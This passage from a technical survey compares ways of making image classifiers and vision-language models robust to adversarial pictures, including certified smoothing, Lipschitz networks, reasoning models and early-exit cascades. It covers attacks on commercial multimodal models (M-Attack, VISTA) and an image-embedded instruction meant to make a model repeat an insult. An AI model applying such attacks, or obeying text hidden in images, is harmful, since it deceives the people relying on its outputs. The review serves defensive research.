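The vote takes 0.15 seconds, which is too slow for online classification or driving but well within the 12-second limit for shop products. Keeping up with 460 products a second would take about 70 such cards. Using 100,000 copies to certify each product would take about 50,000 cards and would miss the limit unless many cards split the work on each picture.

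Latency depends heavily on the hardware. Cohen and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 picture in 15 seconds, using a 110-layer network and 100,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of network and the same number of copies took 9.8 seconds on a data-centre processor and 92 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras. A much smaller network took 33 seconds on the Jetson and 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi. A thousand graphics cards running in parallel could in principle cut the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed for an ImageNet picture to about a tenth of a second.

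### Removing the noise before each vote

The proof holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy pictures correctly. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with σ = 0.5, smoothing a network trained on clean pictures gave a correct, certified label for only 8.4% of images, even counting the smallest radii. Training the network on noisy pictures raised this to 63.4%.

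Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it and the label is counted as a vote. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cleaned the copies with a diffusion model and labelled them with a standard, highly accurate classifier. For ImageNet, they trained neither model further and used 10,000 copies of each picture. The table compares their certified accuracy with Cohen and colleagues' and with the best of the other earlier methods they list.

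| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The gain is large at small radii but disappears at large ones. Large radii need heavy noise, and the diffusion model then tends to add details that belong to another class.

Carlini and colleagues had the diffusion model predict the clean picture in a single step, whereas DiffPure takes a hundred. The classifier recognised these blurry predictions more often than the sharper pictures from the full process. The researchers explain that the model has all the available information at the first step, and that every later step destroys some of it by adding fresh noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that additional denoising steps add variance.

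More denoising steps can improve accuracy if they add no noise. Carlini and colleagues also tried a denoiser that added no new noise and ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a classifier trained only on that dataset from 64.0% to 73.0%. A stronger classifier, trained first on a much larger collection, gained only 1.5 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues measured these accuracies on denoised images without an attack, and they did not certify the slower version.

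Even with one step, the denoiser makes voting slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second on a data-centre processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related method, which denoises each copy in several steps and takes a vote among the results, needed 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet picture with 10,000 copies.

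Lei and colleagues trained a single network to do both jobs. It first learns to give a picture the same internal description at neighbouring noise levels, then learns to classify the noisy copy directly. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher than Carlini and colleagues' on average, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, with 85 times less computation. The program still takes a vote over thousands of copies, but each vote takes far less computation because, as with DBLP, the work of removing noise has moved into training.

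No single noise level σ does well at both small and large radii, because one picture may get its largest radius from light noise and another from heavy noise. Doing well at both requires choosing σ for each picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use one vote to choose σ and another to choose the class. They certify both votes, because an attacker who could change σ might also change the label, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. The extra vote adds about 60% to the computation. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise.

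### Replacing the vote with an estimate

Some programs use fewer copies by stopping once the result is clear. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods on CIFAR-10. The methods used an average of about 5,900 and 7,300 copies per picture, compared with 10,000 for the full procedure. Using far fewer copies than that requires a different kind of guarantee.

Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean picture. On a separate set of pictures, they measure how far its predictions tend to exceed the true vote share, and they subtract a safety margin from every later prediction. One pass then gives both a label and a radius. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a correct label with a positive radius to 70.3% of pictures, compared with 70.9% for the 10,000-copy vote. After about 50,000 pictures, the method has saved as much computation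 as its training used.

The main tests allowed a 25% chance of error, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 0.1%. The safety margin also relies on new pictures resembling the ones used to set it, which an attacked picture may not. The second network is an ordinary feedforward classifier, so an attacker can search for a picture that makes it overconfident. The radius is therefore much less useful against an attacker than one calculated by counting votes on the submitted picture.

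Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, handle this problem directly. Their quick check assumes only that the *original* pictures resemble the ones used for calibration, and its guarantee allows for the attacker's changes. On ImageNet, with a radius of just 0.14, they compared three procedures:

| Procedure | Network passes per picture | Pictures certified |
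|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Quick check alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Quick check, then full smoothing if it fails | 829 on average | 72.4% |

The check takes one pass, and the other 50 choose the label by vote. The guarantee is weaker in return, because the method limits wrong approvals to 5% of pictures only on average and gives no assurance about any particular picture. This may suit a shop that sorts millions of products, but not someone who needs to know whether one road sign is safe from attack.

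Lin and colleagues' faster method is harder to accept as a proof because it samples from an estimate of how noise would affect the network. To make that estimate, it treats most of the network as a straight-line function near the picture. The method cut certification time from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, and from 691 to 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi. They report that a network trained without noise gave correct, certified labels to 85.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

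But the 8.4% figure comes from running the same kind of network on 100,000 noisy copies. If most of those copies had favoured the right class for 85% of pictures, the ordinary count would have shown it. So for most pictures, the new radius must describe the straight-line approximation, not the network's actual votes.

### Certificates from a single pass

Lipschitz networks also offer proofs and are faster than smoothing. Their layers cap the network's Lipschitz constant. If a change of length 1 can shrink the winning class's lead by at most 1, then no change shorter than 0.3 can overturn a lead of 0.3. The certificate takes one forward pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, and has no random error. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current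 leading approaches for ℓ2 changes.

Smoothing, the slow approach, has achieved higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A Lipschitz network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reached 57.2% at a radius of 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42. Carlini and colleagues' smoothing reached 76.7% at 0.25 and 63.8% at 0.5 with a classifier and denoiser trained only on CIFAR-10, and 79.3% and 65.5% with a classifier trained on a larger collection of images. Using a hundred thousand passes therefore substantially increased proven robustness. A fast network with adversarial training may resist just as many changes without anyone being able to prove it.

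Lipschitz networks are improving as they grow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones.

Neither approach proves much about the standard ℓ∞ budget. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on ImageNet. A radius of 0.5 on ImageNet covers changing every value by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Certifying a radius of 12 with 100,000 unanimous copies would require noise with σ above 3, three times the whole colour range, which would leave little of the picture visible.

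The Lipschitz network with those CIFAR-10 results kept only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. The same paper lists networks trained specifically to be provably robust at that budget, with about 35% of CIFAR-10 images certified and only 49% to 52% labeled correctly without an attack.

### Several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that also combines altered copies, but without a proof and with far fewer passes. The small, constant movements of the eye inspired its design. The classifier reduces each CIFAR picture to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and enlarges the results to a common size. It then stacks the four versions and processes them in one pass.

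The method also combines votes from different layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on a network's final answer leaves many of its earlier layers still favouring the right class, so they trained a small classifier on each layer. Averaging the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer decide the result. For example, if three layers score "cat" at 5, 5 and 4 and "dog" at 1, 1 and 20, "dog" has the higher average but "cat" has the higher middle score. Their rule, CrossMax, adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each class.

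They combined three networks with no adversarial training and reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. With some adversarial training, accuracy rose to 78% and 51%, above the best scores on RobustBench at the time. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 72% figure represents 92 images classified correctly.

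In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the released code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. AutoAttack gave scores close to those published with the code. The table shows how accuracy fell as they adapted a PGD attack to the defence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
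| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and runs and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The scores fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when an image counted as robust only if it also survived a second adapted attack. CrossMax had been masking the gradients. The second attack replaced it with a plain average while searching for adversarial images, which gave smoother gradients to follow. The images it found still fooled the full defence.

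Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that attacks on their classifier produce changes people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target is "cat". The same is often true of attacks on adversarially trained networks, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that a network can have this property and still be easy to fool.

The first version of the evaluation had a bug that let the attack make changes up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger and adversarially trained models that produced the highest published scores, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

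## Vision-language models that reason before they answer

A vision-language model, such as the one in the MLPerf shop task, can classify a photograph if the prompt lists the classes. It replies in text, and many recent models can write out their reasoning before giving a label. Users can often limit the length of this reasoning, so the same trained model can answer after five tokens (words or parts of words) or after several thousand.

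### One pass for the picture, many for the words

A typical model classifies a picture in three steps:

1. An image encoder, such as the one in CLIP, turns the picture into a set of vectors in a single feedforward pass.
2. The program gives these vectors to a language model, along with the prompt.
3. The language model writes its reply one token at a time. Each token takes another pass through the language model and depends on all the tokens before it.

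Write *E* for the encoder, *x* for the picture, δ for the attacker's change and *q* for the prompt. The model draws token *i* from

$$r_i \sim p\big(r \mid E(x+\delta),\, q,\, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}\big).$$

The picture appears here only as $E(x+\delta)$, which stays the same however long the text grows. The language model can use the vectors again for every token, but it has no access to the pixels. (Some systems can crop or enlarge a picture while they reason and encode it again, which gives the language model new vectors.)

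If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the encoder produces exactly the same vectors as it would for a photograph of a dog, the language model receives the same input in both cases, and reasoning can't tell them apart. Most attacks leave some trace of the cat in the vectors. Reasoning might use that trace to correct a hasty answer of "dog", but it can't recover information the encoder has lost.

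### Attack-Bard and o1-v

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-v, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that accepts images. They listed the classes in the prompt, varied how much the model reasoned, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

The main test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that its makers altered by up to 16/255 to fool a group of publicly available models, in the hope that the pictures would also fool Google's chatbot Bard. Other tests used the unaltered originals and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that researchers selected because classifiers tend to misclassify them.

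Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning on all three sets. Zaremba and colleagues plotted these results without giving figures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success on Attack-Bard fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of compute shown, a difference of about 14 pictures in 200. In many text tasks in the same study, longer reasoning brought attack success close to zero.

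Accuracy on the unaltered photographs rose too, so some of the 14 pictures may reflect better classification in general. This was also a transfer attack, and one designed against o1-v itself would probably succeed more than 39% of the time. ImageNet-A involves no attacker; its photographs are just hard to classify, like the "challenge" images in the monkey experiments.

### The rich-get-richer hypothesis

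McDonald and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning helped so little with images. Their explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra computation at classification time adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data.

The argument assumes the model has an instruction that would defeat the attack if followed, such as "ignore small disturbances in the picture", either in its prompt or learned in training. Longer reasoning helps the model follow the instruction, but only if the model can make sense of the attacked picture. Adversarial training makes such pictures familiar, so the hypothesis predicts that reasoning helps most in models that are already robust.

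They tested this on three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model:

- The original LLaVA has had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA has an encoder that went through a light round of adversarial training at 2/255.
- Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training at 8/255 twice, once while its encoder learned from web images and again while the whole model learned to follow instructions about pictures.

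On a standard set of questions about pictures, under attack, the three scored 0%, 23% and 61%.

One experiment separated vision from reasoning by having each LLaVA model describe the Attack-Bard pictures in words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then chose a class from the description alone, either with little reasoning or with a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens. One picture showed an American coot, a black water bird. The original LLaVA described the attacked version as an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" in both settings. FARE-LLaVA described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" in both. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with the larger budget.

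Across the whole set, more reasoning did not improve robustness when the descriptions came from the original LLaVA. A short description holds much less information than an encoder's vectors, so this experiment probably exaggerates how much the visual input limits the benefit of reasoning. But it shows that a capable reasoning model can't make up for a poor description of the image.

### Reasoning on attacked photographs

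In the main Attack-Bard test, each LLaVA model chose from 30 labels, one of them correct. It either gave the label's number immediately, in at most five tokens, or first described the picture in detail, in at most 500 tokens. McDonald and colleagues also tested two much larger models without adversarial training, which chose from 1,000 labels. The p-values are for the gain on attacked pictures.

| Model | Clean, label only | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, label only | Attacked, with reasoning | p-value |
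|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 0.042 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 0.0046 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0.0045 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 0.013 |

McDonald and colleagues set their threshold for significance at 0.01, and only the two adversarially trained models met it. At the more common threshold of 0.05, LLaVA and Qwen would have met it too. The gap between LLaVA's gain and Delta2-LLaVA's is only 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 5 points (estimated from the p-values), so chance could explain it.

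The pattern across all five models is more convincing. Reasoning helped the three models without adversarial training 4.5 to 6 points less on attacked pictures than on clean ones, while it helped the two with adversarial training about equally on both. The poor results of the two large models also suggest that size doesn't replace adversarial training.

But reasoning didn't narrow the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, so it didn't repair the damage done by the attack. LLaVA's gap grew from 31.5 points to 37.5, and FARE-LLaVA's stayed at 5.5. Delta2-LLaVA had no gap to close, since it scored 62.0% on both sets before reasoning, so its 11-point gain mainly shows that reasoning makes it a better classifier. The results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which reasoning improves recognition in general and a robust encoder lets that improvement carry over to attacked pictures.

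### A robust encoder for a reasoning model

The LLaVA models reasoned only because they were prompted to. InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. McDonald and colleagues held the reasoning to an exact number of tokens by cutting it off or making it continue. They ran every test 30 times because 200 pictures give noisy results.

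Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped the model little on attacked pictures when it used its original encoder. They helped significantly more after the team gave the encoder a light round of adversarial training on a single machine with four graphics processors. One attacked picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With the robust encoder, the model's 2,048 tokens of reasoning included 28 mentions of the snout. With the original encoder, the reasoning included only four mentions and a claim that the snout was absent, and the model gave the wrong label.

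A further result doesn't fit the idea that the rich get richer. Among encoders that McDonald and colleagues trained with different perturbation budgets, those with smaller budgets, such as 4/255, tended to score higher on attacked pictures after a single token of reasoning, but lower on clean ones. Yet the models that used these encoders gained less from further reasoning. The team suggests that training had already provided most of what reasoning could have added, which would make adversarial training and reasoning partial substitutes.

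### Twenty-five steps or sixty-three

All the Attack-Bard pictures were made against other models. McDonald and colleagues also attacked the three LLaVA models directly, using PGD with full access to the weights. They asked each model for one property of an object, such as the shape of a football, and instructed it to trust the text if the picture conflicted with it. The text included the answer ("A round soccer ball sits in the grass"), and the team added computation by repeating that sentence up to five times, rather than by having the model reason. The attacker tried to make the model reply "Cube".

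The table shows the average number of PGD steps before an attack succeeded, out of 100 allowed, over four pictures and three properties.

| Model | Budget | No sentence | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
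| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |

Delta2-LLaVA isn't listed at 16/255 because no attack on it succeeded within 100 steps, with or without the sentence. At 64/255, the sentence slowed the attack on Delta2-LLaVA a lot but barely affected the attack on LLaVA, as the hypothesis predicts.

Two-thirds of the slowdown came from stating the answer once. The four repetitions added about 12 steps, with standard errors of 8 to 10 steps. Replacing the sentence with random text also slowed the attack on Delta2-LLaVA, from about 16 steps to between 18 and 38, though the team tried this on only one picture. The larger problem is that a real classifier doesn't have the right answer in its prompt, so this test measures how well a model keeps to what it has read, which is a different skill from recognising an object.

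Even taken at face value, the result shows that the attack takes longer but still succeeds. An image counts against robust accuracy whether the attack needs 25 steps or 63. That increase multiplies the attacker's work by only 2.5, and the number of steps needed was already levelling off after one sentence of reasoning.

The average step counts may include failed attacks, though. In a variant of the test at 16/255, attacks on Delta2-LLaVA took 98.6 steps on average without the sentence, with a standard error of 1.4. Those figures suggest that one attack succeeded and the rest failed, and that the team counted each failure as 100 steps. With the sentence, no attack succeeded. If the other averages also mix successes and failures, the number of failures would be more useful than the average, because it converts directly to robust accuracy.

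The attack may also have been coarse. McDonald and colleagues report a step size of 0.1, which on a colour scale from 0 to 1 is larger than the whole 16/255 budget. A finer search might have found pictures that this one missed.

McDonald and colleagues put more weight on what the successful attacks looked like. The attacks on LLaVA resembled noise and left the ball round, while those on Delta2-LLaVA changed it into something like a cube. The shape was more convincing when the prompt contained the sentence. A budget of 64/255 is a quarter of the colour range, which is enough to redraw an object. It is then unclear whether "cube" is a mistake, and the same problem arises with the large perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues showed to people. A better measure of resistance would be the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, with and without the extra computation.

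In another direct attack, the picture contained an insulting sentence that the attacker tried to make the model repeat. An instruction to ignore text in the picture made the attack much harder on Delta2-LLaVA, had little effect on FARE-LLaVA, and seemed to make the original LLaVA easier to attack. The instruction made no model more robust unless the team had already written the start of a suitable reply for the model.

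### Direct attacks on written reasoning

An older study did attack models while they reasoned. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA and two other open models multiple-choice questions about pictures. They attacked the pictures using up to 200 steps of PGD, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and full access to the models' weights. On one set of everyday questions, LLaVA's accuracy under attack was 0.7% when it answered at once and 36.2% when it first wrote a few sentences of reasoning.

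That gain shrank as the attacks improved. Accuracy was 36.2% under an attack that targeted only the final answer, 21.9% under one that also tried to change the reasoning, and 12.0% under one that made the model skip its reasoning. Reasoning also helped the other two models under the first attack, and they too lost accuracy when the attack suppressed it.

Written reasoning can hinder an attacker in the same way as defences that spoil gradients, because choosing a token is a discrete step, like rounding a colour value, and an attacker can't differentiate straight through it. Wang and colleagues held the written text fixed while they computed gradients and refreshed it only every ten steps, because generating it more often took too long. A more exact attack might lower the 12.0% further. The comparison also slightly favours reasoning, because the team tested each model only on questions it had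 answered correctly with reasoning when it wasn't under attack.

### Tests on newer models

Outsiders can't compute gradients for commercial models, so tests of these models use transfer attacks. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which makes one photograph look like a chosen target photograph to several public encoders. With $E_j$ for encoder *j* out of *m*, and *c* and *c′* for random crops, it looks for the change that solves

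$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 16/255}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(E_j\big(c(x+\delta)\big),\; E_j\big(c'(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attack's objective involves only encoders, not any reasoning that follows. If commercial encoders resemble the public ones, the language model receives vectors that already suggest the wrong scene.

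*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) extended the idea with an attack called VISTA. It covers parts of a picture, prompts an open vision-language model to say what the picture now shows, and uses the answers to decide where to concentrate the changes. Both papers had commercial models describe 100 attacked pictures, and counted an attack as successful when the description was similar enough to the model's description of the target. The table pairs models that reason with closely related models that don't, or with the same model with reasoning switched off.

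| Model | Attack | Fooled without reasoning | Fooled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | M-Attack | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | M-Attack | 37% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | M-Attack | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | FOA-Attack, an earlier method | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA | 64% | 60% |

Reasoning made little difference in any row. With 100 pictures, a gap of 7 points or less could easily be chance, and in two of the six comparisons the reasoning version was fooled more often. The choice of attack mattered far more. VISTA fooled the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 six times as often as M-Attack did. VISTA also fooled OpenAI's o3 on 81% of pictures and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 57%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no matching results without reasoning for either model. They describe their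 results on reasoning models as weaker, but the one matched pair hardly supports this.

These figures don't translate into robust accuracy. The models described pictures instead of choosing from a list of classes, and a model may reason less when describing a picture than when making a hard choice. The scoring is also strict on the attacker, because a wrong description that doesn't match the target counts as a failed attack.

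One comparison seems to favour reasoning. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that an attack fooled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models on about 69% of trials, but GPT-5 Nano on only 33% and GPT-5 Mini on 47%. Only the GPT-5 models can reason, but the two generations probably differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause. The attack altered the caption as well as the picture, and the models' task was to judge whether the two matched.

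*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models and the models they were built from kept nearly the same share of their accuracy on images with ordinary corruption, with an average gap of 1.3 points. Training for reasoning lowered that share when the images contained distracting content. The base model kept 92.1% of its accuracy, and its reasoning versions kept 84.4% to 90.3%.

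Better encoders have a clearer effect. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared robust encoders and identified large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text as the critical factor in the whole model's robustness. This training is also the main difference between Delta2-LLaVA's encoder and FARE-LLaVA's.

### Longer reasoning and the picture

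As a model writes more, its own text makes up more of its input, so an early misreading can outweigh the image. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) tested whether models follow the image when it conflicts with what they have already written. Averaged over three pairs of models, reasoning versions followed the image 35.6% of the time and ordinary versions 53.9%. Blocking access to the earlier reasoning greatly improved the results, which suggests that the old text caused much of the problem. None of the images were adversarial, but an adversarial image could start the same process by causing a wrong first description.

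*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model did worse with reasoning than without it on several perception tasks. In a test with pictures of celebrities, when reasoning corrected a mistake on an original picture, it usually did so within a short chain, while failures continued out to about 2,000 tokens.

Zaremba and colleagues saw something similar in their text tasks. At nearly every effort setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the longest reasoning than on typical replies. A reply with unusually long reasoning is therefore no safer than a typical one, though the length may not cause the errors, because a confusing input may cause both the long reasoning and the error.

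Longer reasoning can also hurt by giving an attacker more to read. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning made text models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning. A classifier that returns only a label does not show its reasoning to the attacker.

### From tokens to seconds

McDonald and colleagues report reasoning length in tokens but don't give latencies. The table converts their token counts to times at two assumed generation speeds, excluding the time needed to encode the image and process the prompt.

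| Setting | Tokens | At 50 tokens per second | At 200 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 5 | 0.1 s | 0.03 s |
| LLaVA models with reasoning | up to 500 | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| InternVL on the weevil | 2,048 | 41 s | 10 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget | 16,000 | 5.3 min | 80 s |

The 12-second limit for shop products allows 500 tokens at either speed, but 2,048 only at the faster one. At the faster speed, a driving system with 67 milliseconds per image could write about 13 tokens, and an online classifier with 15 milliseconds could write three. Extra processors don't help much, because the model has to finish each token before it starts the next. But it can process all the words of a prompt in parallel, so the repeated sentences in the direct attack test would have added compute but very little latency.

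The shop would have to generate up to 230,000 tokens a second to keep up with 460 products a second at 500 tokens each, and over 900,000 at 2,048 tokens each. Adversarial training of the encoder doesn't increase either figure. On the attacked Attack-Bard images, Delta2-LLaVA scored 62.0% with at most five tokens, 17.5 points more than the original LLaVA scored with up to 500.

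## Networks that decide how long to compute

Most of the slow classifiers described so far spend about the same time on every image. Many photographs don't need that much time, because a shallow network can label them correctly. A classifier that stopped early on easy images could use a much slower method on the rest and still have a low average latency. But the classifier has to decide which images are easy, and an attacker can influence that decision.

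### Ways to stop early

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers attached at several depths. After each one, the program either accepts the label or runs the next layers. This saves computation because some images need fewer layers than others for a confident prediction, as Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane explain in *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks* (2021).

The usual stopping rule is a threshold. With $p_k$ for the class probabilities at exit *k*, *H* for their entropy and $t_k$ for a limit chosen in advance, the image leaves at the first exit where

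$$H(p_k) < t_k .$$

Other networks use the highest class probability instead of the entropy. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes a "patience" rule from language models, which stops the computation when enough exits in a row give the same answer. The stopping rule can also be learned. SkipNet, for example, uses the activations of one layer to decide whether to run or skip the next block.

A two-stage system applies the same idea to two separate networks. It accepts the fast model's label if that model is confident enough, and otherwise passes the image to a slow model. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) paired a small network that scored 75.2% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that scored 94.1%. Together they scored 92.2%, with about half the images sent to the ResNet-18.

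### Average time and worst time

If the fast stage takes $T_{\text{fast}}$, the slow stage takes $T_{\text{slow}}$, and the system passes on a share *q* of the images, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = T_{\text{fast}} + q\,T_{\text{slow}}, \qquad T_{\max} = T_{\text{fast}} + T_{\text{slow}} .$$

Suppose the fast stage takes 5 milliseconds for every image and the slow stage adds 500 milliseconds for 2% of them. The average latency is 5 + 0.02 × 500 = 15 milliseconds, and the worst case is 505 milliseconds. The average equals the limit in MLPerf's online classification test, but the system would fail the test because 2% of requests exceed the limit and only 1% may.

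*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied EdgeBoost, a real system of this kind that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. A small network on a local device takes 1.3 milliseconds, and a large one on a data-centre processor takes 27.4. The system sends an image to the large network when the gap between the small network's two highest class probabilities is too small, which happens for 46% of ordinary images. The average time is therefore about 14 milliseconds per image, not counting delay from the network connection. The system's accuracy is 89.8%, compared with 74.3% for the small network alone and 90.8% for the large one.

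### Confident, wrong and never passed on

An attacker can beat a two-stage system in two ways. Write *c*(*z*) for the fast model's confidence in image *z*, τ for the threshold and *y* for the true class. The attack succeeds if some image *z* within the perturbation budget satisfies

$$\big(c(z)\ge\tau \ \text{ and } \ \text{fast}(z)\neq y\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \big(c(z)<\tau \ \text{ and } \ \text{slow}(z)\neq y\big).$$

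The first condition doesn't involve the slow model. If an attacker can make the fast model confident and wrong on 60 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 40%, even if the slow model never makes a mistake.

Ordinary attacks often produce such images even though they aren't designed to. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) used a score called efficacy to measure how much computation early-exit networks save. It is close to 1 when nearly all images leave at the first exits and 0 when none leave early. They attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 8/255 with a version of PGD that raises the average loss over all the exits.

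| Early-exit network | Efficacy, clean | Efficacy, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 89% | 10% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 87% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 | 0.93 | 87% | 3% |

The low accuracy is unsurprising because none of these networks had adversarial training. But the attacked images also exited the networks earlier than clean ones, even though they needed more computation.

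Damaged images can cause the same problem without an attacker. When Mitra and colleagues tested their system on sequences of images with added blur, snow or noise, the share it passed on fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%.

Replacing confidence with a mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem either. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied chains of classifiers that try to certify their labels, meaning they prove that no change to the image within a given radius would alter the label. The first model that can certify its label gives the chain's answer. Suppose the first model labels a picture of a cat "dog" but can't certify that label, so the second model answers and certifies "cat". A change within the certified radius can move the picture to a point where the first model can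 certify "dog". The chain's answer then changes, even though each model's certificate is valid.

In one case, an attack designed for such chains cut a chain's accuracy to 11%, although its claimed certified accuracy on the test set was 97%. Under attack, the chains' accuracy was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single model.

### Robust early exits

An early-exit network can resist attacks fairly well if training covers every exit. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added six early exits to a ResNet-38 and two to a MobileNetV2, and trained them on adversarial images. A ResNet-38 trained only against attacks on its final exit had 42.7% accuracy under attacks on that exit, but only 5.6% under attacks on the second exit. The best version was trained on images chosen to raise the loss across all exits. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with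 compute in millions of multiplications per image.

| Network, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average compute |
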